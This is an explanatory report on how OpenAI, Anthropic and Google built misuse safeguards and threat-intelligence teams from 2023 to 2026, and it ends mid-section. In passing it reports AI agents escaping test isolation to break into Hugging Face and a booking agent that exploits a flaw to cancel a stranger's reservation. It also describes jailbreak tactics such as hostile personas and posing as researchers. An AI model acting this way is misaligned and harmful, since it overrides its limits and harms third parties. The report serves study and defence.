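# Misuse safeguards and threat-intelligence teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 2023 to 2026

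## What misuse safeguards and threat-intelligence teams do

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop large AI models and offer free or paid access to them, mostly under the names ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some people who use these models want help with fraud, hacking, weapons or abuse. To stop them, the three companies built up software that screens requests and answers, rules for closing accounts, and teams of investigators who trace organised groups and publish their findings between 2023 and 2026. *Safeguards* are all the technical and human measures a developer uses to prevent, detect and respond to misuse of a model in use. *Operational safety work* is the part of safeguards that continues for as long as people use the model, which includes monitoring, investigating, enforcing and responding. *Alignment research* is separate work on making models reliably pursue intended aims.

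### Misuse, misalignment and a gym in Melbourne

*Misuse* means that a person deliberately uses an AI model to cause harm. *Misalignment* means that a model pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, separate the two by whether the user or the AI has bad intent, because defences against bad people differ a good deal from defences against bad systems. They define misalignment fairly narrowly, requiring that the system cause the harm knowingly, in a loose sense of that word. An AI that overloads a power line without knowing the line needs maintenance has made a mistake instead. They also warn that misuse, misalignment and mistakes overlap.

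Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a spying operation that is a clear case of misuse, because the model did what its users wanted and their aims were harmful. Anthropic calls the operators GTG-20006 and links them to Russian state espionage. They used AI to run phishing campaigns, break into email accounts and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Their AI agents also checked whether security products detected the group's malware, and rewrote it until none did. Anthropic counted more than 20 targeted organisations, most of them in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. In July 2026, by contrast, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the models' actions misaligned with their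 assigned tasks.

In August 2026 the Australian press reported on a man who had asked his AI assistant to book a gym class that was already full. The assistant found a security flaw and booked him into classes months beyond the normal limit, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). Later he was fourth on a waitlist and asked whether he could move to the top. In the exchange reproduced in Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), the agent answered that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and that it had tried cancelling the spot of the first person on the waitlist and succeeded, which moved him up to third.

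Australia's cyber-security agency, ASD (2026), classified the incident as goal misalignment, specifically specification gaming, in which a system reaches its objective through a loophole that its user would not have wanted. The OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), a partly AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, describes the same event as misuse. ASD's reading is more persuasive because the man had asked for a place in a class, not a break-in. The case is still difficult for safeguards, since a filter that scored only his request would rightly pass it and miss the harm in what the agent did next.

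In September 2026, OpenAI was preparing to release Astra, a model with unusually strong hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists two ways the model could cause severe damage: malicious people could use it, or it could take unauthorised actions with no malicious person involved. OpenAI guards against misuse with refusals, classifiers and the disruption of hostile groups. It guards against unauthorised actions with alignment training and with monitors that read the model's reasoning and can halt a task.

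Aligning a model does not by itself prevent misuse, because a model that faithfully carries out its user's wishes will do so for a criminal too, unless something else stops it. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse of future, generally intelligent systems. They think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle, but still see a need for robustness, control methods and good governance.

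### One request, layer by layer

Suppose that someone asks a chatbot for a program that steals saved browser passwords and passes itself off as a software update.

A usage policy states which uses are forbidden. It blocks nothing by itself, but it defines what the later safeguards should look for. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company's Safeguards team writes the policy, then has outside specialists in areas such as terrorism and child safety test the model's answers to difficult prompts against it. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* prohibits fraud, illegal activity, sexual exploitation of children, and attempts to get around the safety protections.

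The next safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer teaches the model to decline certain requests. When Anthropic's safeguards staff find harmful answers, they can ask for changes to the reward model, the component that grades answers during training. People who want a password stealer therefore tend to write a *jailbreak* rather than ask for one plainly. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to refuse. Google saw attackers pose as security researchers and as students in hacking competitions to get Gemini to answer. A jailbreak is *universal* if it works across most prohibited questions, which makes it far more useful to an attacker than a trick that works once.

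Training alone makes a model refuse many harmful requests, but not all of them. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards still have to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve. Removing the dangerous ability from the model altogether would be neater, but Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the technique remained elusive and might damage legitimate uses too much.

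An *input classifier* is a separate model that scores a user's request for prohibited content and can block the request. Anthropic runs several versions of Claude as classifiers at once, each checking for a different kind of harm. Anthropic can also steer Claude's reply instead of blocking the request. For example, if a classifier flags a user as possibly seeking malware, Anthropic can add instructions to Claude's system prompt, the standing directions that the model reads before the conversation.

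An *output classifier* does the same job on the main model's answer. This helps when a request is disguised in code or fiction but the answer is still recognisably a working password stealer. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) instead of its text. OpenAI added classifiers of this type with GPT-5.6.

All of these tools produce *false positives*, harmless requests or accounts that the system wrongly flags. An example with invented numbers shows why they are hard to avoid. Suppose 100 of ten million requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would catch 95 harmful requests but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. A stricter setting catches more attackers but also annoys more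 customers. OpenAI warned Astra's users that its checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

Some harm is visible only when many requests are examined together. A request for one political comment seems harmless, even if it is one of ten thousand to be posted under invented names in an *influence operation*, an attempt to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. To detect such cases, the developer runs a later automated review. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for signs of misuse across the whole account, a method it calls hierarchical summarization.

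This review needs stored data. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, the company keeps prompts, their context and the answers from the Gemini API for 55 days. Other companies' software uses this API to call the model. Some business customers of AI developers want *zero data retention*, a contract under which the developer does not keep their requests and answers and so cannot review them later. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports that Anthropic now requires queries to its Fable model to be kept for 30 days so that it can detect misuse.

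Human reviewers assess cases after they are flagged. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company's reviewers look at the conversation, its context and the account's behaviour over time, then dismiss the case, find a violation or escalate it for closer review. For child sexual abuse material, OpenAI states that internal experts review content only when a classifier has flagged it. This protects privacy, but those experts do not see what the classifier misses. User reports, which OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists alongside automated detection, are a partial remedy.

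If the reviewers confirm the violation, *account enforcement* follows. It consists of warnings, limits, bans and referrals applied to a user or organisation, rather than the blocking of a single request. Google's steps for the Gemini API start with an email asking about the customer's purpose, followed by usage limits, suspension and, as a last resort, permanent closure. OpenAI may also ban the same person's other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones, and it notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. All of these companies' decisions are based on probabilities, and both OpenAI and Google offer an appeal. Enforcement can also change how the earlier layers treat an account. For example, Astra refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk.

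### What the investigators add

Most cases end with action against the account. A few look like the work of an organised group, and these go to *threat intelligence* teams, which investigate who is behind harmful activity, how they work and what they want. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* divides the work into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share.

In the *detect* step, leads come from Anthropic's own tools and enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources, so an investigator can find an account that no classifier flagged. In the *investigate* step, investigators reconstruct what the person was doing and how, which includes linking accounts that belong together. *Attribution* is the judgement, with a stated confidence, of who is behind an operation, and Anthropic attempts it only where the evidence allows. In the GTG-20006 case, Anthropic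 describes its attribution as "consistent with public reporting" that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a name for a Russian hacking group. AI has made attribution harder. Investigators used to treat skilled work as a hint that a state was behind it, but Anthropic no longer considers sophistication a reliable signal because a lone operator with a good model can now run a campaign that once needed a team.

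In the *disrupt* step, Anthropic bans the accounts. The group loses access to Claude but keeps its stolen data and servers, and can still use other models. So in the *share* step, Anthropic passes its findings to governments, partners and the public. The most useful part of such a report is often the list of *indicators of compromise*, technical traces such as a domain or file hash that let others recognise the same attacker.

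In the remaining step, *strengthen*, teams use their findings to improve the layers that first handle a request. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber violations between March 2025 and March 2026, then updated its classifiers and widened its probes to cover the riskiest behaviour it had found. After one investigation, Google DeepMind strengthened both its classifiers and Gemini itself. Google does not train models on the data it logs for abuse monitoring of the Gemini API, so presumably it applies what it learns from those logs without using them as training data. The developers reported all these improvements themselves, and knowing that a classifier was updated doesn't tell readers how much more it now catches.

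### Why the work grew

Between 2023 and 2026, developers may have come to value operational safety work, or they may have added it to satisfy laws, company rules or commercial needs while alignment research kept its higher standing. There are four explanations to weigh, and all of them can be partly true.

The first explanation is that developers came to see the work as a central part of making AI safe, and so gave it money and authority. Anthropic says it publishes its threat reports because it believes it has a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of its services. That may well be sincere, but a company would say the same thing if its lawyers or sales staff had asked for the report, so such statements are weak evidence for this explanation.

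Rules may instead have required these safeguards. OpenAI's moderation page refers to online safety laws in Britain and Australia and to a Brazilian statute on children. The developers have also set *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which they have promised stronger safeguards. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own framework, which meant that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was then obliged to strengthen its safeguards. Such promises are hard to interpret as evidence, because the company wrote the rule it has to obey, and the rule may reflect what the company valued at the time.

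Commercial and reputational interests could also explain much of what these teams do. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers biological misuse, surveillance and *illicit distillation*, which is training a rival model on another developer's outputs without permission. Distillation of this kind most directly harms the developer whose outputs are used. Google (2026) calls the related practice of model extraction "a type of corporate espionage". Threat intelligence is also a product. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) appears on Google's cloud-computing site below an invitation to contact the company and get a demo.

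Another possible explanation is that the teams grew because the threat did. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in May 2026 that attackers had moved from early experiments to "industrial-scale application" of AI. Google also announced the first case it knew of in which an attacker had a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that Google believed was developed with AI. Anthropic found that a method of automated attack it had documented in one suspected state campaign in November 2025 had since spread to every class of actor it investigated. These findings are serious and come from people with unusual access, but those people belong to the teams whose growth is in question, and more investigators will find more cases even if the number of attackers stays the same.

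### Six tests

Since the explanations overlap, no single fact will separate them. Six questions help.

1. **Did the action come before a legal duty?** A safeguard that predates any law requiring it counts against the legal explanation. It counts less if the law was already in draft, and it does nothing to exclude commercial motives.
2. **What cost did the developer accept?** The costs include computing power, lost customers, delay and legitimate work wrongly blocked. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, which is a real cost, though perhaps a temporary one.
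3. **Can the teams delay a release?** OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections against both misuse and unauthorised actions by the model. It describes this as a decision of the company. Whether the staff who work on misuse could have forced such a delay against the wishes of the product side is a separate matter, and it is the one that counts.
4. **Do findings change training and research?** If investigators' work ends in bans and press coverage, it is closer to customer policing. If it alters how the next model learns, or what researchers choose to study, it has a place in the core of the company.
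5. **What staff, pay and prestige does the work get?** The comparison has to be with alignment research in the same company. Growth in headcount alone says little when the whole company is growing.
6. **Does the work survive when it becomes costly?** A developer can easily keep a safeguard that customers barely notice. The harder case is a large client that refuses data retention, or a rival that releases a similar model with fewer restrictions.

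## 2022 to 2023: content moderation comes to AI developers

OpenAI began giving outside developers access to its language models in June 2020. By then, social media companies had spent years writing rules about what people may post and finding posts that broke them. OpenAI adopted their methods and much of their list of things to look for.

According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company built its early detection around risks that research had predicted, such as misleading political text and malware. Past influence operations had relied on people writing long misleading articles, so OpenAI capped the length of the model's answers. A pilot study then found that such caps had little effect on violations. By March 2022 OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse its GPT-3 model, some for purposes much more mundane than propaganda,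 such as spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. Content moderators already knew this kind of material well, so a content filter was a reasonable next step.

### The 2022 classifier

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's filter, a small GPT model that scored text for five kinds of content: sexual, hateful, violent, self-harm and harassment. It also gave separate scores for three severe subcategories: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence. The written rules made finer distinctions than these scores. Under hate, for example, a derogatory stereotype counted as a violation, but a hateful remark quoted for commentary did not.

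The list covers the kinds of content that Facebook moderators already handled. It has no category for fraud, malware or weapons, so a request for a program that steals passwords would normally not have been flagged. Markov and colleagues used "misuse" more broadly than this report does, to mean any use that the moderating body does not want to allow.

People labelled the examples used to train the classifier. When the instructions were vague, labellers relied on their own judgement and contradicted each other, so the researchers held regular sessions on borderline cases and rewrote the rules. To check the labels, auditors drew 10 texts per category that labellers had marked as violations, and 10 that the model rated more likely than not to be violations. They didn't use a random sample because nearly all texts are harmless, so a labeller who marked everything as safe would have looked almost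 perfect. To find remaining mistakes, the team split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and had it score the other. Someone then checked a portion of the cases where the model and the label disagreed.

The harder problem was finding enough bad examples at all. Only 0.017% of the prompts that OpenAI sampled contained hateful threats. At that rate, labellers would have to read nearly 600,000 prompts to collect 100 examples. Markov and colleagues therefore used *active learning*, in which the current model helps choose what people label next. It worked as follows:

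1. The team took a large random batch of real traffic, masked personal information and had the current classifier score it.
2. It selected some texts at random, some with high scores, and some with scores close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.
3. People labelled the selection, and the team trained a new classifier on the enlarged data and started again.

In a three-round test, the team scored 500,000 texts per round and selected about 2,000 for labelling. About 40% of the selected texts contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of texts chosen at random. Hateful threats appeared in 0.67% of the selected texts, 22 times the 0.03% rate in the random ones.

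The paper compares the finished classifier with Perspective API, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit for spotting toxic comments. The comparison uses a measure that combines *precision*, the share of flagged texts that are violations, with *recall*, the share of violations that the tool flags. A perfect tool scores 1.

| Test data | OpenAI's classifier | Perspective API |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's test set, hateful content | 0.80 | 0.69 |
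| OpenAI's test set, violence | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Posts from Stormfront, a far-right forum, hate | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Jigsaw's comments, insults | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Jigsaw's comments, threats (categories match only roughly) | 0.61 | 0.75 |

OpenAI's classifier did best on data OpenAI had labelled, and Perspective mostly did best on Jigsaw's. Markov and colleagues found this unsurprising, since the two teams defined their categories differently. OpenAI's lead on the Stormfront posts is better evidence because neither company had labelled them, but the lead is small.

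In another of the paper's experiments, the team trained a classifier on about 90,000 public examples and tested it on OpenAI's real traffic, where it scored only 0.06 for self-harm. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the score to 0.09, and adding 60,000 labelled samples of real traffic as well raised it to 0.62. A developer therefore could not rely on a ready-made filter and had to keep collecting and labelling what its own users wrote. Even the best version was far from reliable in some categories, scoring about 0.45 for harassment.

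The paper reports other weaknesses. Only about 5% of the training samples were in a language other than English, and deliberate misspellings could cause the model to misclassify text. An early version classified the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. The researchers reduced this bias with template sentences that applied the same insult either to a group of people or to an object such as a blanket. The finished model could still give higher hate scores to texts containing the word "gay".

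OpenAI made the classifier free to its API customers in August 2022. The announcement, *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022), promises a lower risk of customers' products "saying" the wrong thing and gives the example of a company that makes virtual characters. The paper also mentions that customers want to reduce brand risk. OpenAI therefore had commercial motives from the start, as well as wanting to keep harmful text from users. It also had some evidence that safety work helped its business, since it had ended the waiting list for its API after growing more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse.

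### Refusals and a filter

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, it relied mainly on refusal training and its Moderation API classifier. OpenAI's launch post (2022) states that the company had tried to make the model refuse inappropriate requests and was using the Moderation API to warn about or block some unsafe content. The company expected both missed violations and false positives "for now" and asked users to report them. Users did report problems, though often on social media. According to Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator*, people posted embarrassing answers they had obtained, and a Vice reporter used a jailbreak to get descriptions of sex acts involving children.

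OpenAI's practice at the launch suggests that it expected to rely mainly on refusals and a filter to prevent misuse. But in March 2022 it had written that there was "no silver bullet for responsible deployment", and it had been reviewing customers' planned uses and limiting how much they could generate.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, released with the model in March 2023, describes both the progress and the failures of refusal training. OpenAI had GPT-4 grade answers against a written multiple-choice rubric that distinguished proper refusals from evasive ones and from harmful content, then used the grades as an extra reward during training. Because an early version had also refused innocent requests, OpenAI rewarded the model for answering prompts known to be harmless. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content.

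The system card nevertheless calls the protections "brittle in some cases". One of the most effective attacks was to write a system prompt that gave the model a hateful persona. The card recommends several levels of defence and describes some that OpenAI already had. Reviewers checked the classifiers' decisions, staff investigated odd patterns in API traffic, and users who repeatedly broke the rules received warnings, suspensions or, in severe cases, bans. OpenAI was therefore already acting against accounts by early 2023, but it said little about the people behind them.

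### GPT-4 as moderator

The classifier of 2022 learned its categories from labelled examples, so a change of policy meant new labels and new training. GPT-4 could read the policy itself. In August 2023, OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) proposed the following procedure:

1. Policy experts write a guideline, then pick a small number of examples and label them according to it. OpenAI calls this the golden set.
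2. GPT-4 reads the guideline and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers.
3. The experts look at the disagreements and ask GPT-4 to explain its labels. If the guideline turns out to be ambiguous, they clarify it.
4. They repeat the second and third steps until they are satisfied with the policy.
5. The finished policy goes into use as a classifier. To handle large volumes cheaply, a developer can train a much smaller model on GPT-4's labels.

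If a policy forbids "advice on stealing cars", GPT-4 might flag a question about how thieves defeat immobilisers that an expert would allow. The mistake may be in the policy, which doesn't mention questions from worried owners. The expert can add a sentence and rerun the test the same afternoon. OpenAI claimed that this shortened the cycle of revising and testing policies from months to hours, made labels more consistent and spared human moderators some of the distress of reading harmful material.

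That last benefit addressed a real criticism of OpenAI. Semafor recounts that a Time investigation found OpenAI had paid workers in Kenya to label descriptions of child abuse, torture and suicide, and that some of them reported being traumatised. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did better than lightly trained moderators but worse than experienced ones. It also warned that the model might have absorbed biases in training and that people should keep checking its decisions. Techdirt's *OpenAI Says GPT-4 Is Great For Content Moderation* accepted that automation had a role but argued that OpenAI was a bit too trusting.

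OpenAI used the method on its own services and offered it to other companies. The Star's *ChatGPT creator OpenAI is testing content moderation systems* (2023) presented it as a possible use for AI tools that had not yet earned much revenue. According to Anthropic, by 2025 some of the classifiers that guarded Claude also worked from written instructions alone.

### Where the staff came from

Dave Willner was OpenAI's first head of trust and safety, the usual name for this work at social media companies. According to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Dave Willner*, he joined Facebook in 2008, was on its original team of moderators and wrote its first systematic content policies. He later built the community policy team at Airbnb, left in 2021 and advised OpenAI before joining it. He started in the role in February 2022, about nine months before ChatGPT's release, according to Business Standard's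 *OpenAI's head of trust and safety Dave Willner quits. Here is why* (2023). When he announced his departure in July 2023, he said the growing demands of the job had affected his family life. His explanation is consistent with a team under strain, but it is weak evidence of how OpenAI treated the work.

Anthropic was recruiting for similar work by May 2023. Its job advertisement *Trust and Safety Threat Investigator* (2023) sought someone to invent new ways of detecting abuse, study individual cases and identify malicious actors. It asked for experience in trust and safety or close work with content moderation. Alex Sanderford, who became Anthropic's head of trust and safety policy and enforcement, had built TikTok's policy area for integrity and authenticity from scratch after ten years in national security, according to Aspen Digital's *Alex Sanderford*. By December 2023, Anthropic's *Trust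 and Safety Analyst* (2023) mentioned separate teams for policy design, policy enforcement and responsible deployment.

Anthropic also hired Jason Clinton from Google. He joined in April 2023 after working on security for the Chrome browser, where he defended against "advanced persistent threats" (skilled, patient hacking groups), according to a National Cryptologic Foundation biography. His job at Anthropic was to protect the company and its models from intruders, which is separate from stopping customers who misuse the models.

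Google already employed many investigators before it had a public chatbot. Its Threat Analysis Group tracked government-backed hackers who attacked Google's users, and Mandiant, a security firm Google had bought, investigated break-ins for clients. Google could later extend this work to AI, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic started largely from content moderation and had to start tracing organised groups.

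### The promises of 2023

On 21 July 2023, the day on which Willner announced his departure, the White House presented voluntary commitments by seven companies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among them, as EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists. The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains these promises about misuse:

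- The companies would test major new models for misuse, with outside experts, and pay particular attention to biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks.
- They would work towards sharing information with each other and with governments, including on attempts to get around safeguards.
- They would offer rewards to outsiders who report weaknesses such as unsafe behaviour.
- They would publish the results of safety tests and describe appropriate and inappropriate uses of each significant new model.
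- They would "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams".

The last promise sets no budget or staffing level and gives no one the power to stop a release. None of the commitments requires a company to monitor accounts or ban anyone. Those about particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and others already available. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that the text did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. OpenAI's classifier and Willner's appointment predate the commitments, so the commitments cannot explain them. They could more plausibly have encouraged the later sharing of threat reports, though they called for a forum and did not require publication.

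Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, went further, but only for catastrophic risks, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by a model (Anthropic, 2023). Fraud and ordinary hacking fell well below that threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* explains that the policy did cover deliberate misuse, such as terrorists or states using a model to make biological weapons. The company promised to pause scaling its models, delay their release, or both, whenever it could not meet the safety procedures for their level of ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) later summarised this as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk "below acceptable levels".

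*Responsible Scaling*, a critique from the policy institute IAPS, argued that Anthropic's thresholds probably allowed too much risk. It also pointed out that some thresholds were relative. For example, the tentative misuse threshold for a more advanced class of models compared the risk of misuse with AI to the risk without it. Under such a threshold, the permitted risk rises whenever the world without AI becomes more dangerous.

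OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act autonomously. OpenAI promised to release a model only if it rated medium or lower in every area once safeguards were in place. A model rated high before safeguards could therefore be released only if they lowered its rating. The 2022 classifier could have done little to lower these ratings, since none of its eight scores covered hacking or biological weapons.

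## 2024: the first public reports on state hackers and covert influence

Two months after OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, it began to name groups that had misused its models. On 14 February 2024, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft announced that they had shut out five government-linked hacking groups. OpenAI published two longer reports that year, in May and October. It claims in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) that it was the first AI research lab to publish such reports.

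### Five hacking groups

The hackers mostly used OpenAI's models for research, translation and routine programming. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) lists the groups, and Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) gives more detail on each:

- Forest Blizzard, which Microsoft links to Russian military intelligence, researched satellite communications and radar imaging and asked for help with basic scripts.
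- Emerald Sleet, a North Korean group, looked for experts and think tanks that work on North Korea. It also drafted text that was probably meant for spear-phishing, which is sending emails written to trick a particular person.
- Crimson Sandstorm, which Microsoft connects to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, wrote phishing emails, including one meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the group had built. It also asked how to disable antivirus software.
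- Charcoal Typhoon, a group affiliated with the Chinese state, researched companies and security tools, debugged code and wrote text that it could have used for phishing.
- Salmon Typhoon, also affiliated with the Chinese state, translated technical papers and asked about intelligence agencies. When it asked for code that looked malicious, the model declined.

Neither company had found any particularly new techniques or any significant attacks that used the models. OpenAI concluded that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for hacking, and noted that outside experts had reached the same view when they tested GPT-4. It didn't say how many accounts it had closed, so readers can't tell whether a few hackers had tried ChatGPT or whole groups relied on it.

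OpenAI's first public case depended on leads from Microsoft, which was already tracking more than 300 groups, 160 of them tied to states. Microsoft told OpenAI which servers and other infrastructure the groups used so that OpenAI could look for matching accounts. OpenAI wrote that sharing information with others reflected its "voluntary commitment" to safe and transparent AI, presumably referring to the White House promises of 2023. Those promises did not require publication, so OpenAI went somewhat further than it had agreed to.

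### Five influence operations with few readers

OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), published in May, covers five operations the company disrupted in the previous three months. The last column gives OpenAI's rating of how far each spread, from 1 (least) to 6 (most).

| Operation | Run from | Use of OpenAI's models | Audience | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad Grammar | Russia | Debugging code for posting on Telegram; short political comments | Very few likes or replies | 1 |
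| Doppelganger | Russia | Comments in five languages; translating and editing articles | On the site 9GAG, typically 5–10 upvotes and 15–200 downvotes | 2 |
| Spamouflage | China | Comments and articles; debugging; summaries of posts by government critics | Some posts apparently viewed only by OpenAI's investigators | 2 |
| International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM) | Iran | Articles in English and French; website tags | 10, 76 and 274 followers on three social networks | 2 |
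| Zero Zeno | Israel, by the political campaign firm STOIC | Articles, comments and invented people, mostly about the Gaza conflict | A YouTube channel with one video and no views | 2 |

These operations used the models to write more text with fewer language errors, but this didn't bring them readers. Some operators faked an audience instead. Spamouflage posted an attack on the Chinese dissident Cai Xia, and all ten comments on it came from accounts that also posted the operation's text. Doppelganger's posts on X typically had about 1,000 shares but no likes or replies, which led OpenAI to suspect that the shares were fake.

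The operators were also careless. Bad Grammar posted the model's refusal messages as comments, and IUVM published website tags that included a reply from the model. The model also refused some requests, such as Doppelganger's for cartoons of European politicians.

According to KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported in the same week that several operations it had removed used AI, but that this hadn't made them harder for the company to disrupt. Meta's agreement is useful because it could see the operations' posts and accounts and had no reason to defend OpenAI's models. However, in GZERO Media's *Generative influence using AI to sow chaos online*, Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University cautions against putting too much weight on OpenAI's report. One reason for caution is that OpenAI could only describe operations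 it had found, and careless operators are easier to find.

### The October update

By October, OpenAI had disrupted more than 20 operations since the start of the year. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) describes 11 cases, including three hacking groups:

- SweetSpecter, a suspected Chinese group, asked about software flaws and about ways to attack a car manufacturer's systems. It also sent malware to OpenAI's own employees.
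- CyberAv3ngers, which public reports link to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, is known for attacks on industrial equipment, including one that disrupted water services in part of Ireland for two days. It asked for the default passwords of industrial devices.
- STORM-0817, an Iranian group, debugged Android malware that could copy a phone's contacts, call logs and location. It also worked on a tool for collecting Instagram profiles and seems to have tested it on a journalist critical of the Iranian government.

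OpenAI again judged that the models had given these groups little they couldn't get from public sources.

Four of the operations disrupted in 2024, when over two billion people were expected to vote, had produced some material about elections. None built a lasting audience. The case that attracted the most attention began in June, when an account on X posted a fake error message that appeared to come from a Russian troll who had run out of ChatGPT credit. People shared it widely, but OpenAI found that its models could not have produced the message and that the account's owner was probably in the United States.

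Across the three reports, OpenAI concluded that AI helped people do familiar things faster but gave them no important new ability. It based this mostly on comparing what people had asked for with what they could have found elsewhere. That comparison is reasonable for a request such as a default password, but less convincing for an operation OpenAI called A2Z, which was run from the United States and often praised the government of Azerbaijan. A2Z used the models to invent social media users, analyse other people's posts and write replies in at least 11 languages. OpenAI identified about 150 of its accounts and wrote that an operation of this size would probably once have needed a large team of trolls. AI may therefore let a small firm run an operation it could never have afforded, though it adds little for a government that already employs such a team.

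A2Z still reached few people. The most popular X account that OpenAI found had 222 followers. The 2024 conclusion about hacking was outdated by 2025, when developers were reporting on AI agents that carried out intrusions.

### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI's ratings come from a scale that Ben Nimmo published in 2020, when he was head of investigations at Graphika, a company that analyses social media. He later wrote OpenAI's May 2024 report. In *The Breakout Scale* (2020), Nimmo argues that investigators can't practically measure how a live operation changes opinions. They often don't know what it was trying to achieve, and many other things influence what people think about a war or an election. But an operation has to reach a community before it can persuade anyone there, and investigators can observe that. They first identify where the operators planted their message, then look for *breakout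 moments*, when the message spreads from there to new communities. The scale has six categories:

1. The message stays in one community on one platform. In 2017, a Polish operation produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and died out within a couple of hours.
2. The message either reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading beyond the communities where the operators planted it.
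3. It spreads among several communities on several platforms, but mainstream media haven't picked it up. The QAnon conspiracy theory was at this stage before newspapers covered it.
4. Mainstream media repeat it. For example, Reuters briefly reported a false story from a fake website that an Iranian operation had set up.
5. Celebrities or politicians repeat it, which brings it a large new audience and some of their credibility.
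6. It leads to a change of policy or another concrete action, or it includes a call for violence. Nimmo's example is Russia's theft of Democratic Party emails in 2016, because senior party officials resigned after the leak.

Stop News, a Russian operation in the October report, shows how the rating works. The operators used OpenAI's models to write comments for X and articles for websites posing as news outlets in Africa and Britain. They also made images with DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator. Because they used several platforms, the operation was at least Category 2. Its social media following did not justify a higher category, since most of its X accounts had fewer than 100 followers and Meta counted only 2,100 followers in total on Facebook and Instagram.

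But the websites had also arranged "information partnerships" with real organisations, including a church in Yorkshire and a school in Wales, which announced the partnerships on their own sites. OpenAI took this as some evidence that real people in different settings were engaging with the operation, and put the operation in Category 3. It didn't qualify for Category 4 because OpenAI reported no mainstream coverage.

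OpenAI rated none of the influence operations in its 2024 reports above Category 3. A Category 3 rating doesn't mean that the operation changed anyone's views on Ukraine in Yorkshire, and OpenAI didn't know what the operators wanted from the partnerships. Each rating describes an operation at a single moment, so it can go up or down later.

The scale works poorly for operations that don't need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper on the ICML machine-learning conference's website, proposes a framework that also covers individual conversations between people and AI, and operators who slowly become part of a community. Anthropic had called for something similar in April 2025, after it found a business that ran fake social media personas for political clients. OpenAI faced a milder version of this problem in 2024 with Bet Bot, a network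 that used sports chat on X as cover for sending people gambling links, apparently in private messages. OpenAI put it in Category 2 but acknowledged that it had only partial evidence.

### How an investigation works

OpenAI's published cases show in more detail how the steps of threat intelligence work in practice:

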